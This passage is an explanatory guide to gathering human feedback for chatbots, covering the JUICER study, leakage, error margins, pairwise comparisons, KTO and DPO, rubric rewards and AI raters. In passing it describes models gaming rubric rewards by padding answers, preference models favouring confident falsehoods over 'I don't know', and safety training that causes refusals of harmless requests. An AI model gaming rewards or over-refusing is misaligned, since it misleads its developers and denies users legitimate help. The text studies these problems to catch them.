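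The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a bound on the error of a model trained on different people's preferences. If the group of raters is fixed, part of that bound remains no matter how many examples each person rates, because the group may differ from everyone else. The bound is lowest when every example comes from a different rater, though careless raters would then be impossible to identify. The result is still a good reason to prefer 500 raters with 300 responses each to a group as small as LaMDA's, if training the extra people is affordable.

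### JUICER: stretching 7,768 labels

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) tried to get more from a small number of labels by having models produce the rest. Their system, JUICER, used conversations in which crowdworkers had judged every reply from a chatbot that could search the internet. After a bad reply, the crowdworker explained what was wrong in their next message, as in "That's a quick topic change!", and sometimes also wrote a correction.

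To imitate a project with few ratings, the researchers kept the yes/no labels and corrections for a random 20% of the training replies and hid the others. This left 7,768 labelled replies, about half of them good. They kept all the written explanations, since these were part of the conversations. JUICER then worked in four steps:

1. Train a satisfaction classifier on the yes/no labels, and a second model, the corrector, to turn a bad reply and the explanation of its fault into a better reply.
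2. Use the classifier to label the remaining 80% of replies.
3. For each bad reply, generate 60 possible corrections and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. Discard cases where the explanation seems too vague to help, such as "You are talking nonsense!"
4. Train the dialogue model again on the good replies and the corrections.

The classifier's results show how badly a test can mislead a developer when its conditions differ from real use. They are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad replies that the classifier recognizes. Random guessing scores 50%.

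| Input to the classifier | Test conversations | Conversations on new topics | Deployed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and reply | 74.5% | 71.5% | 56.6% |
| Context, reply and the user's next message | 95.8% | 96.7% | 59.7% |

The next message helped the classifier a great deal in the crowdworkers' conversations because a complaint followed every bad reply. The classifier could recognize the complaint without judging the reply. People who used the deployed chatbot weren't asked to explain its faults, so the complaint was often missing. The last column covers 923 replies from 81 conversations, and a gain of three points in a sample that size could be due to chance.

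Without the user's next message, the classifier still fell from about 75% to 57%. The deployed chatbot, BlenderBot 3, was newer and had different users and faults, and Shi and colleagues hadn't trained the classifier on any of its replies. Adding a few hundred labels from the deployed system would have been sensible. The version that uses the next message also can't choose which reply to send, because the user hasn't answered yet.

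Crowdworkers then chatted with the retrained dialogue models and judged each reply:

| Dialogue model | Good replies | Final rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2, the starting model | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Trained on the 20% sample's written corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |

JUICER alone raised the share of good replies by 8.7 points but barely changed the rating of whole conversations. Adding DIRECTOR, which steers the model away from words that led to bad ratings, improved both.

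### What the labels contributed

JUICER used written explanations and corrections as well as yes/no labels, so its gain can't be attributed to the labels alone. Training on just 1,376 written corrections raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 39.4%, most of the way to JUICER's 41.9%.

Shi and colleagues also tested a version without the corrections that JUICER generated, trained on the written corrections plus the replies that the classifier labelled good. Its word overlap with human-written replies was 15.8 on the test set, compared with 15.6 for the version trained on the written corrections alone, and the two tied at 17.9 on new topics. Adding the generated corrections raised the scores to 16.2 and 18.5. On this crude measure, the extra labels added almost nothing by themselves. The labels also depended on written feedback, because the classifier had used the users' next messages.

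The yes/no labels were more valuable when training used the bad replies too. Three comparisons give similar estimates:

| Comparison | Without DIRECTOR | With DIRECTOR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels only, all of the training data | 33.2% | 37.8% | 4.6 |
| JUICER, 20% of the labels and corrections | 41.9% | 45.5% | 3.6 |
| Detailed corrections, all of the training data | 42.0% | 47.0% | 5.0 |

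Yes/no labels therefore seem to have added about four or five points, whether or not the model had other feedback. The full set of labels, five times as large as JUICER's sample, improved the model less on its own than the 1,376 corrections did. But a correction takes longer to write than a rating, and the paper doesn't compare the two at equal budgets.

In the same experiments, the benefit of more corrections shrank quickly. Training on all 6,601 corrections gave 40.3% good replies, less than a percentage point more than training on 1,376. Perplexity kept improving with more corrections, but word overlap did not. After the first thousand or so corrections, the chatbot's developers would probably have gained more from a different kind of feedback.

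### Keeping the test separate from the training

*When Does Small Data Work?* (2026), a study of crowd safety on pilgrimages to Mecca, identifies leakage as one of two serious errors in testing models that have few labels. Leakage means that the model gets information it wouldn't have in real use. The complaints in JUICER's conversations are close to leakage. In dialogue, leakage also happens when developers split their data by response. The context of a conversation's sixth response includes the fifth, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on most of the test example. All the responses from a conversation should go into the same set, and so should conversations that start with the same prompt.

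The other error is mistaking a chance result for learning, which a permutation test can detect. The developer shuffles the training labels, retrains the classifier and records its test score, then repeats this many times. If the real classifier scores no better than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it learned anything from the labels. The test takes little compute for a small classifier and is worth running when there are only a few dozen examples of a fault.

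The test also needs new raters. If the people who rated the training data think that any joke is unsafe, the classifier will learn to reject jokes, and the same people will approve of the result. New raters would be more likely to expose the problem. They shouldn't know which model wrote a response, since raters who expect one model to be better may rate it higher. Experts should also label a sample of the test, in case the instructions mislead both groups of raters.

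Three raters per response may not be enough to compare two models reliably. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of raters per item for such comparisons. When the calculation accounted for each rater's habits across items, the number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, the set of safety ratings from a large and varied group, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. A strict rater is strict on every response, so adding responses doesn't cancel out the error. Few dialogue projects could pay for 100 ratings per response, but having the same people rate both models at least stops a strict group from making one model look worse.

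### Free chat and untrained measures

Google's main tests of LaMDA used fixed contexts, but it also ran a smaller test in free chat. Crowdworkers talked to versions of LaMDA that played Mount Everest or recommended music, and to the pre-trained model in the same roles. Other crowdworkers then judged whether each response was helpful and whether it suited the role, with three ratings per response.

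Helpfulness was a good quality to test because LaMDA's quality ratings had not covered it. If developers test only the qualities they trained on, a model can score well by learning what raters tend to reward. LaMDA's responses were helpful 65% of the time when it played Mount Everest, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model, and 57% compared with 31% when it recommended music. The test used the version of LaMDA that could also search for facts, so the improvement can't be credited to the yes/no ratings alone.

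The helpfulness test also revealed faults. About 30% of the Everest responses contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. About 9% of the music responses didn't recommend any music, and about 7% had a broken link. A response with a broken link could easily be rated sensible, specific and interesting.

Developers need several such measures, including some that training should not change. After safety training, they could check how often the model refuses harmless requests, how long its responses are and whether it still answers factual questions correctly.

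### Comparing the model with people

Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers write responses to some of the test contexts, and other crowdworkers rated these in the same way as LaMDA's. LaMDA scored higher on interestingness, but the researchers warn that the human responses may be a weak baseline. The writers had little training and no financial incentive to write well, although they were told to be interesting. Only about a quarter of LaMDA's responses were rated interesting, so a person could do better without being especially witty.

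The safety comparison is more informative because LaMDA remained far behind the crowdworkers, who were ordinary people paid no bonus. Beating such a weak baseline would not have been impressive, but falling short of it is worrying and shows that the model clearly had room to improve.

A developer who wants a stronger baseline could give writers enough time and pay them a bonus for each response that raters find interesting. For a specialized chatbot, the writers should know the subject, so a music recommender should be compared with someone like a record shop employee. The developer should also check that writers don't paste in a chatbot's answers, or the test will compare one model with another.

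### How precise a score is

Even a well-designed test uses only a sample of possible conversations. If a share p of n responses passes, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

LaMDA scored 95.2% for safety on 1,458 turns from the held-out adversarial conversations, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The model before the final stage of fine-tuning scored 94.6%. If the two tests had used separate contexts, the 0.6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

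Since both versions answered the same contexts, a better method is to count the contexts where their labels differ. A gain of 0.6 points is about nine responses. Suppose the new version fixes 45 unsafe responses and introduces 36 new ones. The net gain is nine, but a difference of that size is common by chance among 81 changes, because the standard deviation is √81, or nine. If the new version had fixed nine and introduced none, the evidence for an improvement would be much stronger. The total score is the same in both cases, so developers can tell them apart only if they keep the label for every response.

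The formula for the margin assumes that responses are independent, but responses in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If each conversation supplies k responses and their correlation is c, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)c). LaMDA's safety test had 1.25 turns per conversation, so the effect is small. The deployed chatbot in the JUICER study had about 11 replies per conversation, so a correlation of 0.1 would make the margin about 1.4 times as wide. Testing one or two responses from each of many conversations is therefore better than testing every response from a few.

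A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If a model's true rate of unsafe responses is u, the chance of seeing none in 1,458 independent tests is (1 − u)¹⁴⁵⁸. This is 5% when u is about 0.2%, so a test with no failures can't rule out a rate of one in 500. At a million responses a day, that would be about 2,000 unsafe responses daily. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

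Rating that many responses is expensive, but developers can concentrate on the riskiest ones and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest does this for posts that break its rules. Pinterest uses a model to make risky and widely viewed posts more likely to enter the sample. An AI model labels the sampled posts, with checks against a reference set, and the calculation gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be chosen.

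The same approach works for a chatbot. In this worked example, a classifier divides a million responses into 10,000 risky ones and 990,000 others, and people rate 1,000 from each group:

| Group | Responses | Rated | Found unsafe | Each rated response represents | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

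The estimate is 2,990 unsafe responses, or about 0.3%. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about six, too few to learn much about the faults. But a third of the estimate depends on one response from the second group, so the developer should rate more of those before trusting the total. Skipping that group would hide every fault the classifier misses.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
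|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high, but most alarms are false | Unsafe responses are rare | Report the share of violations caught and the share of safe responses flagged |
| The classifier does well in testing and poorly after launch | Users, topics or faults differ from those in the collection | Rate a few hundred responses from the deployed system |
| Adding one piece of information makes the classifier almost perfect | Leakage | Confirm that the information exists when the program has to decide |
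| Test responses closely resemble training responses | The developer split the data by response | Keep whole conversations and repeated prompts in one set |
| Scores rise with the length of the response | Noisy labels, or raters who favour length | Compare long and short responses of similar quality |
| More labels no longer help | The model is too small, or the raters share a misunderstanding | Try a larger model, and have experts relabel a sample |
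| The original raters see an improvement and new raters don't | The model learned the first group's habits | Have both groups rate the same responses, and ask experts about the differences |
| Fixed contexts show an improvement, but free chat doesn't | Faults build up over several turns | Rate late responses in long conversations |
| The safety score rises while helpfulness falls | The model refuses or avoids harmless requests | Count refusals on a set of safe requests |
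| The model beats people | The writers had little time, training or incentive | Pay for good responses and use writers who know the subject |
| A new version gains less than a point | Sampling error | Count the responses that improved and those that got worse |
| The test finds no unsafe responses | The test is too small or too easy | Calculate 3/n, then add new adversarial contexts |

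## Choosing between yes/no ratings and other feedback

Developers can also pay raters to write corrections, choose the better of two responses or give scores on a scale. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations to compare some of these options. Their dataset, FITS, later supplied the labels and corrections for JUICER.

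### Several kinds of feedback on the same replies

Crowdworkers chose a task, such as finding recipes for healthy food, and asked a chatbot for help. After each reply, they said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words and picked its cause from a list. If they blamed the search query, they wrote a better one. If they blamed how the chatbot used the search results, they marked the relevant passage. For any other fault, they wrote a correction. The program then used their input, so the conversation could progress even with a poor chatbot.

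In the first round of training data, crowdworkers approved 19,868 of 38,523 replies. For the rest, they supplied 5,179 queries, 6,875 passages and 6,601 corrections. Xu and colleagues used this feedback to improve two chatbots that search the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. SeeKeR writes out the relevant information before it writes its reply, which makes it easier to train each step separately. Crowdworkers then talked to the improved chatbots and judged every reply:

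| Feedback and method | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Yes/no ratings, used to rerank candidates | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Yes/no ratings, used to pick candidates for fine-tuning | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Yes/no ratings, used with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrections | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to separate components | 42.0% | 56.7% |
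| Corrections to separate components, plus yes/no ratings with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections helped BlenderBot 2 more than any method that used only yes/no ratings. For SeeKeR the order was reversed, and DIRECTOR, which uses the ratings to guide the choice of each word, beat corrections by 3.3 points. This may be because SeeKeR was better to begin with. Reranking works only if some candidates are good, and SeeKeR probably produced more good ones. It also had fewer of the faults that corrections address. Crowdworkers found a fault unrelated to search in 18.1% of BlenderBot 2's replies and 13.2% of SeeKeR's.

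For SeeKeR, every gain except the one from written comments was statistically significant at the 5% level. BlenderBot 2's gain from DIRECTOR was also significant, and its larger gains from corrections presumably were too, if the samples were of similar size. But these tests compared each method with the original chatbot, so they don't show that corrections are better than DIRECTOR for one chatbot and worse for the other. The researchers could also add approved replies when they trained on corrections, so the yes/no ratings may account for part of the gains from corrections.

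Crowdworkers also scored each whole conversation out of 5, and yes/no ratings did less well on this measure. BlenderBot 2 scored 3.09 originally, 3.07 with DIRECTOR and 3.37 with corrections. SeeKeR's score barely changed with either method, but corrections to separate components raised it from 3.52 to 3.64, and adding yes/no ratings raised it to 3.73.

It helps to know which component failed, and a "no" on the final reply doesn't identify it. BlenderBot 2 needed a better search query in 12.1% of its replies. DIRECTOR with yes/no ratings reduced this only to 11.4%, while corrections to separate components reduced it to 8.4%. However, the component corrections raised the share of replies that used search results badly from 18.6% to 20.8%. Adding yes/no ratings to these corrections with DIRECTOR reduced it to 16.1%, the lowest for any of the methods.

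The LaMDA paper left open whether choosing among candidates helps more than training on selected text. In BlenderBot 2, the two had almost the same effect, with gains of 2.9 and 3.2 points. This only partly answers the question, because BlenderBot 2 trained on its own best candidates, while LaMDA trained on online conversations.

### What each kind of feedback costs

Xu and colleagues did not equalize the time crowdworkers spent on each kind of feedback. If rating a reply took 5 seconds and writing a correction took a minute, rating all 38,523 replies would take about 54 hours, while JUICER's smaller sample of 7,768 ratings and 1,376 written corrections would take about 34. Training on those corrections alone raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies by 6.2 points, compared with 4.6 points for DIRECTOR with all the ratings.

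On these timings, corrections are better value than ratings for BlenderBot 2. If each correction took three minutes, the smaller sample would take about 80 hours, and ratings would look like better value. For SeeKeR, even the full set of corrections gained only 2.9 points. Developers should therefore time both tasks in the pilot and test both kinds of feedback on their own model before paying for a large collection.

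Corrections may also stay useful for longer than ratings. A good answer to a question remains good when the model changes, whereas ratings of an old model's replies may describe faults that the new one no longer has. JUICER's classifier had this problem when it judged replies from BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3 itself, with 175 billion weights, trained on component corrections that crowdworkers had made to much smaller chatbots, and 64.8% of its replies were good. It also trained on other conversations, so that result isn't due to the corrections alone.

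### What a pairwise comparison adds and leaves out

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used pairwise comparisons. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Anthropic trained a preference model to predict the choices, then used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable.

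Pairwise comparisons can rank responses that have the same yes/no label. If 86.5% of responses are safe, as in LaMDA's safety data, two responses drawn at random have the same safety label 77% of the time. The label doesn't distinguish them, but a rater who compares them might still find one clearer or less risky. Comparisons are especially useful when most of a model's responses already get good yes/no ratings.

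A comparison doesn't record whether either response is acceptable. If the preference model gives responses A and B the scores s_A and s_B, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

A model trained on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores to predict which response a rater will prefer. Scores of 3 and 2 give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of −7 and −8. No particular score therefore marks the point at which responses become safe. If one answer to a question about a kidney infection recommends uranium and the other recommends drinking essential oils, the rater still picks one as better. A developer who wants to block dangerous responses needs some absolute judgements to set a threshold.

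Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Guessing would give 50%. The figure isn't comparable with Meena's 76% for sensibleness, which measured agreement among crowdworkers on a yes/no question. Anthropic had chosen its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without checking their choices against known answers. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because training averaged out some individual mistakes.

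Comparisons also become harder as models improve. The preference model's accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Bai and colleagues suggest that sophisticated responses take more ability to judge and were less common in the training data, and that two good responses are usually closer in quality.

Asking crowdworkers which response is better overall can hide specific faults, much like asking one broad yes/no question. Anthropic told crowdworkers to reward honesty, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. Anthropic's preference model also gave a much higher score to a detailed but inaccurate account of American presidential elections than to an honest "I don't know". LaMDA's separate fact-checking task would have been more likely to catch both problems.

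Raters who are shown two responses can mark each one as acceptable or not, then choose the better one. The developer could then tell whether the chosen response was the better of two good ones or the better of two bad ones. Reading the context probably takes most of the raters' time, so the extra answers should add little.

### Asking how strongly raters prefer a response

Anthropic's raters could also indicate how strong their preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and treated all the others alike. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that ignoring the strength of preferences can make a ranking more accurate. The "binary feedback" in its title means a choice between two items, not a yes/no rating of one response.

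Extra detail can make ratings less reliable. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, and that half of the raters on each side say "strongly", which counts double. The average vote is 0.3 in A's favour, with a variance of 2.41. If every vote counts as one, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96. The average squared divided by the variance is about 0.037 for the graded votes and 0.042 for the equal votes, so graded votes would need about 12% more raters for the same reliability.

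The proof makes the strong assumption that people are as likely to say "strongly" when two items are almost equal as when one is far better. The word then carries no information about the size of the difference and only adds noise. If raters reserve it for large differences, as they probably do when one response is dangerous, ignoring it could discard useful information. A developer can check by comparing how often raters say "strongly" for pairs with small differences and pairs with large ones.

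### Which method detects which difference

Feedback that works for training a model may not be the best way to test it. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers evaluate BlenderBot3B and three similar chatbots using several methods. The table gives the share of conversations in which BlenderBot3B won on the question of which chatbot people would prefer to talk to. For methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers calculated this share by repeatedly drawing ratings of each chatbot and comparing them.

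| How the other chatbot differed | Yes/no rating of each reply | Score from 1 to 5 at the end | Choice between two replies | Choice between two conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 55% | 58% | 74% | 77% |
| 90 million weights instead of 2.7 billion | 59% | 60% | 49% | 56% |
| No fine-tuning on dialogue | 64% | 71% | 93% | 70% |

Raters noticed the difference in reply length mainly when they saw both chatbots' replies. Replies that made little sense stood out most when raters compared them with better ones during a conversation. Single ratings were slightly better at detecting the subtle difference in the chatbots' size. Smith and colleagues tested only three pairs of chatbots, so these findings are reasonable starting points rather than firm rules.

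A high percentage doesn't always mean the method is accurate either. The calculation assumes that BlenderBot3B is the better chatbot, but raters may have favoured longer replies. In training data, that preference would teach a model to be wordy. If length is a concern, the developer should compare responses of similar length.

Single ratings also take less time when there are many chatbots or questions. Choosing between replies took an average of 5.7 hours for each pair of chatbots on each question, while single ratings took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions. Comparing every pair among four chatbots on three questions would take about 103 hours, and rating each chatbot would take about 18. The two methods would not be equally precise, because the numbers of ratings differ.

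Scores from single ratings depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so the researchers tested all four chatbots at the same time. A developer who rates an old model in March and a new one in June could mistake a change in the raters for an improvement in the model. Comparisons largely avoid this problem.

### Scoring against comparing

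*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that scores are sure to contain at least as much information as comparisons only if people make the same kinds of error in both tasks. If they do, and a rater gives one response 5 and another 3, the developer can work out which is better, as with a comparison, and also by how much.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, who either estimated a number for every item or chose the item with the larger number from each pair. The researchers then converted the estimates into choices and compared the errors. Direct choices had fewer errors in all seven, as these four examples show:

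| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Time to choose | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The taglines are closest to dialogue, and for them the difference in error was only two points. Because the taglines had no correct answers, "error" here means how often participants disagreed with each other. Participants may also have saved some of the time by answering fewer questions, since someone shown ten items in five pairs makes five choices instead of ten estimates.

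Having fewer errors doesn't settle the matter, since a choice gives less information than an accurate score. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how well each method could recover the true quality of d items from n answers. If the random errors in scores have a standard deviation of σ_c, the best achievable average squared error is

dσ_c² / n.

For comparisons with errors of size σ_o, the resulting error is a constant times dσ_o² / n. Both methods' errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so which method is better depends on the sizes of the errors, not on how much data is collected. The researchers could only prove wide limits for the constant, so a developer can't use the formula to choose. They advise trying both methods on a small sample with known answers.

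In estimates of the true values from five workers at a time, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, scores had slightly less error (0.350 against 0.358), though comparisons still put the paragraphs in a better order. The scores in these experiments were numbers, often on a fine scale. A yes/no rating requires less precision, so it may avoid some of the errors of scoring, but raters still have to decide what is good enough for a yes.

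### When scores and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that scores and comparisons of language-model responses often disagree. It compared people's scores for individual responses, from 1 to 7, with people's choices of the better response in each pair, where "equal" was also an option. In about 60% of 500 pairs, the scores implied a different result from the choice.

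In most of these cases, only one method produced a winner. In 27.5% of the pairs, the comparison had a winner but the scores were equal, and in 17.5%, the scores had a winner but the comparison was a tie. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, which is still about a third of those in which both had a winner. In one example, raters who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

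Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between the scores and the choices in the 500 pairs was 63.1%. Switching methods therefore seems to have changed the answers about as much as switching raters did.

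The choice of evaluation method still affected which model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scorer on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to select a response from 64 candidates. When people compared the selected responses with another model's, the ratings-based scorer raised the win rate by 5.3 points over no selection, and the comparison-based scorer raised it by 11.2 points. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement, so the test should include at least one other method.

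### Training on single labels or on pairs

KTO can use every yes/no rating, but DPO needs pairs of responses to the same context, one rated yes and the other no. With LaMDA's mix of safety labels, only about 23% of contexts with two responses would have one safe and one unsafe response. With four responses per context, about 44% would have at least one of each. Both figures would be lower in practice because responses to the same context tend to get the same rating.

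Comparisons can always be converted into single labels, but when both responses are good, the loser is wrongly labeled "bad". Even so, KTO does not consistently do worse than DPO on data from comparisons. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), KTO clearly beat DPO when both trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on Anthropic's comparisons, and it kept responses to a more reasonable length. In a second experiment, DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses, and on a test of truthfulness. KTO did better on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores short conversations, and at following instructions that a program can check. Each method used its best value of β, so poor settings probably don't explain the differences.

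*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers tested programs that models had written, then built both the DPO pairs and the KTO labels from the same passing and failing programs. In one set of results, KTO did better on five of seven measures and DPO on two, with no gap above 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels came from running code, so the result doesn't show how well the methods work when human raters disagree.

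None of these experiments had raters judge the same responses with both yes/no ratings and comparisons, so they compare training methods but don't show which kind of question to ask raters. A developer who already has yes/no ratings has little reason to buy comparisons just to use DPO. Comparisons are easier to justify when most responses already pass the yes/no questions.

### Ratings on a scale

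The best argument for a scale is that some improvements matter more than others. Suppose a new version of a model corrects a dangerous dose in one answer and makes another answer slightly less elegant. Compared with the old version, it wins once and loses once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using comparisons alone can reliably find the model people would prefer overall, because comparisons don't record the size of each difference. Whitfill and Slocum, who wrote the paper, collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response. Models trained on these amounts did better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, than models trained only on comparisons.

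Yes/no ratings are a partial solution. If the old version gave an unsafe dose and both versions of the other answer are acceptable, the new version gains one safe response and loses none. But yes/no ratings don't record how serious a failure is.

People use rating scales differently, which is the main objection to them. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7, and human raters gave many of them a 7, which leaves little room to separate good responses. Asking raters how much money they would offer for an improvement has a similar problem, since richer people may offer more for the same one. A good compromise is to ask a yes/no question first and rate severity only when a response fails. Most responses then need one answer, and raters use the scale where severity matters most.

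### Yes/no rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of yes/no questions, often written for a single request. To use it as a reward, a model checks each item and the program calculates

reward = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the response passes item i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the item's weight. As a worked example, a rubric for the question about a kidney infection could give 4 points for telling the user to see a doctor, 3 for giving no dose of any oil and 1 for saying that oils don't cure infections. A response that only leaves out the last item has a reward of 7/8, or 0.875.

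Rubrics are useful when experts are scarce, because a doctor, for example, can write a list of criteria once and a model can then check thousands of responses against it during training. The separate items also show what was wrong with a response, which a single "bad" label doesn't.

The strongest argument against rubric rewards is that they reward only what is on the list. A model can earn full marks by adding a sentence for each item, even if the answer is confusing or includes dangerous advice that the doctor didn't think to forbid. Bad items also distort the reward, as in the checklist that would fail the correct answer "C". The AI checker also makes mistakes, so developers should have it check each item separately and have people read some of the responses with the highest rewards.

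### AI raters

The obvious reason to use a model as the rater is that it costs less than crowdworkers. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5, about 0.6 cents each. They paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons, about 1.3 cents each, which included running every pair a second time in the opposite order. If the model's answer changed, they recorded a tie. That same year, Pang and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 16 cents per comparison.

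GPT-3.5 also agreed with the majority of three people almost as often as a fourth person did (60.5% of comparisons, against 62.7%). But the half-points for ties make this less impressive. If about 31% of the majority answers were ties, as in the 500 human comparisons, a rater who always answered "equal" would score about 65%. Developers should test an AI rater on pairs with a clear winner, where it can't do well by answering "equal".

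*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that the models it tested sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking could fit their answers. Adding or removing an irrelevant option also changed their preferences. Current models are much stronger, but developers can easily run the same checks on any new model they use as a judge.

Recent models still have difficulty predicting personal reactions. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.4 on people's emotional ratings of news items. GPT-5.4's comparisons matched the order of the human ratings about 70% of the time for how stirring an item was and 77% for how pleasant it was. When the human ratings were only one point apart, agreement fell to 63–67%. No judge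 could reach 100%, because people are inconsistent about their own feelings. Combining comparisons from five judges did 2.0 to 5.6 points better than having a judge score each item directly, so comparing seems to help models too.

These results support using AI raters for clear faults and human raters for questions of taste. The most serious risk is that an AI rater that misapplies a rule will do so across the whole dataset, whereas a careless crowdworker affects only some of the labels. A developer should therefore compare the AI rater's answers with a human reference set separately for each question, and repeat the check whenever the AI rater or the dialogue model changes.

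### Matching the feedback to the problem

| Goal | Kind of fault | Feedback to try first | Expertise needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block unacceptable responses | Clear violations of a rule | Yes/no ratings | Trained crowdworkers, with experts for the reference set | Low per response, but rare faults require many responses |
| Improve responses that are already acceptable | Dull, unclear or awkward writing | Pairwise comparisons | People who resemble the users | Moderate, since raters read two responses |
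| Teach answers that the model rarely gives | Missing knowledge or skills | Corrections | People who know the right answer | High per response, though a thousand or so may be enough |
| Repair a chatbot with several components | Poor searches or misuse of sources | Corrections to each component, plus yes/no ratings | People who can judge each step | High |
| Decide which faults to fix first | Faults that differ greatly in severity | Yes/no ratings, with a severity scale for failures | Experts, or the people the fault would harm | Slightly more than yes/no ratings |
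| Improve long answers in a specialist field | Omissions and errors of detail | Yes/no rubrics as rewards | Experts to write the items | High to set up, low per answer |
| Label a very large number of responses | Obvious faults that a model recognizes reliably | AI raters, with regular human checks | Someone who can build and maintain a reference set | Very low per response |
| Compare two versions of a chatbot | Replies that differ in length or coherence | Pairwise comparisons in conversation | Ordinary crowdworkers | Moderate, and rises quickly with the number of versions |
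| Track many versions on several qualities | Changes in one quality, such as interestingness | Yes/no ratings of all versions on the same days | Ordinary crowdworkers | Low per version |

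## Ratings from users instead of paid raters

Crowdworkers, experts and AI raters all cost money, but a public chatbot can collect free ratings from its users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. These ratings look the same in the data as other yes/no ratings, but users give them under very different conditions.

Paid raters answer a defined question, whereas a user who presses thumbs down may mean that the reply was wrong, rude, too long or unwelcome. Usually only one user sees a reply, so there is no majority vote, and developers can't compare raters to estimate their error rates. Users also choose which replies to rate. They have a personal stake in the answer, which can make them better or worse judges than crowdworkers. Someone who runs the code a chatbot wrote knows whether it works, but someone who asks which oils to take for a kidney infection probably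 can't spot bad medical advice, and may be annoyed when the chatbot says to see a doctor.

### Who rates and what a thumb means

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), early users rated 6.6% of replies from the version with 3 billion weights and 7.0% from the one with 175 billion. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers 2.76 million replies from the first three and a half months, of which users rated about 4.5%. Only 31% of users gave any feedback. At a rating rate of 4.5%, a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would still collect 45,000 ratings daily, almost as many as the 48,348 rated responses in LaMDA's safety data.

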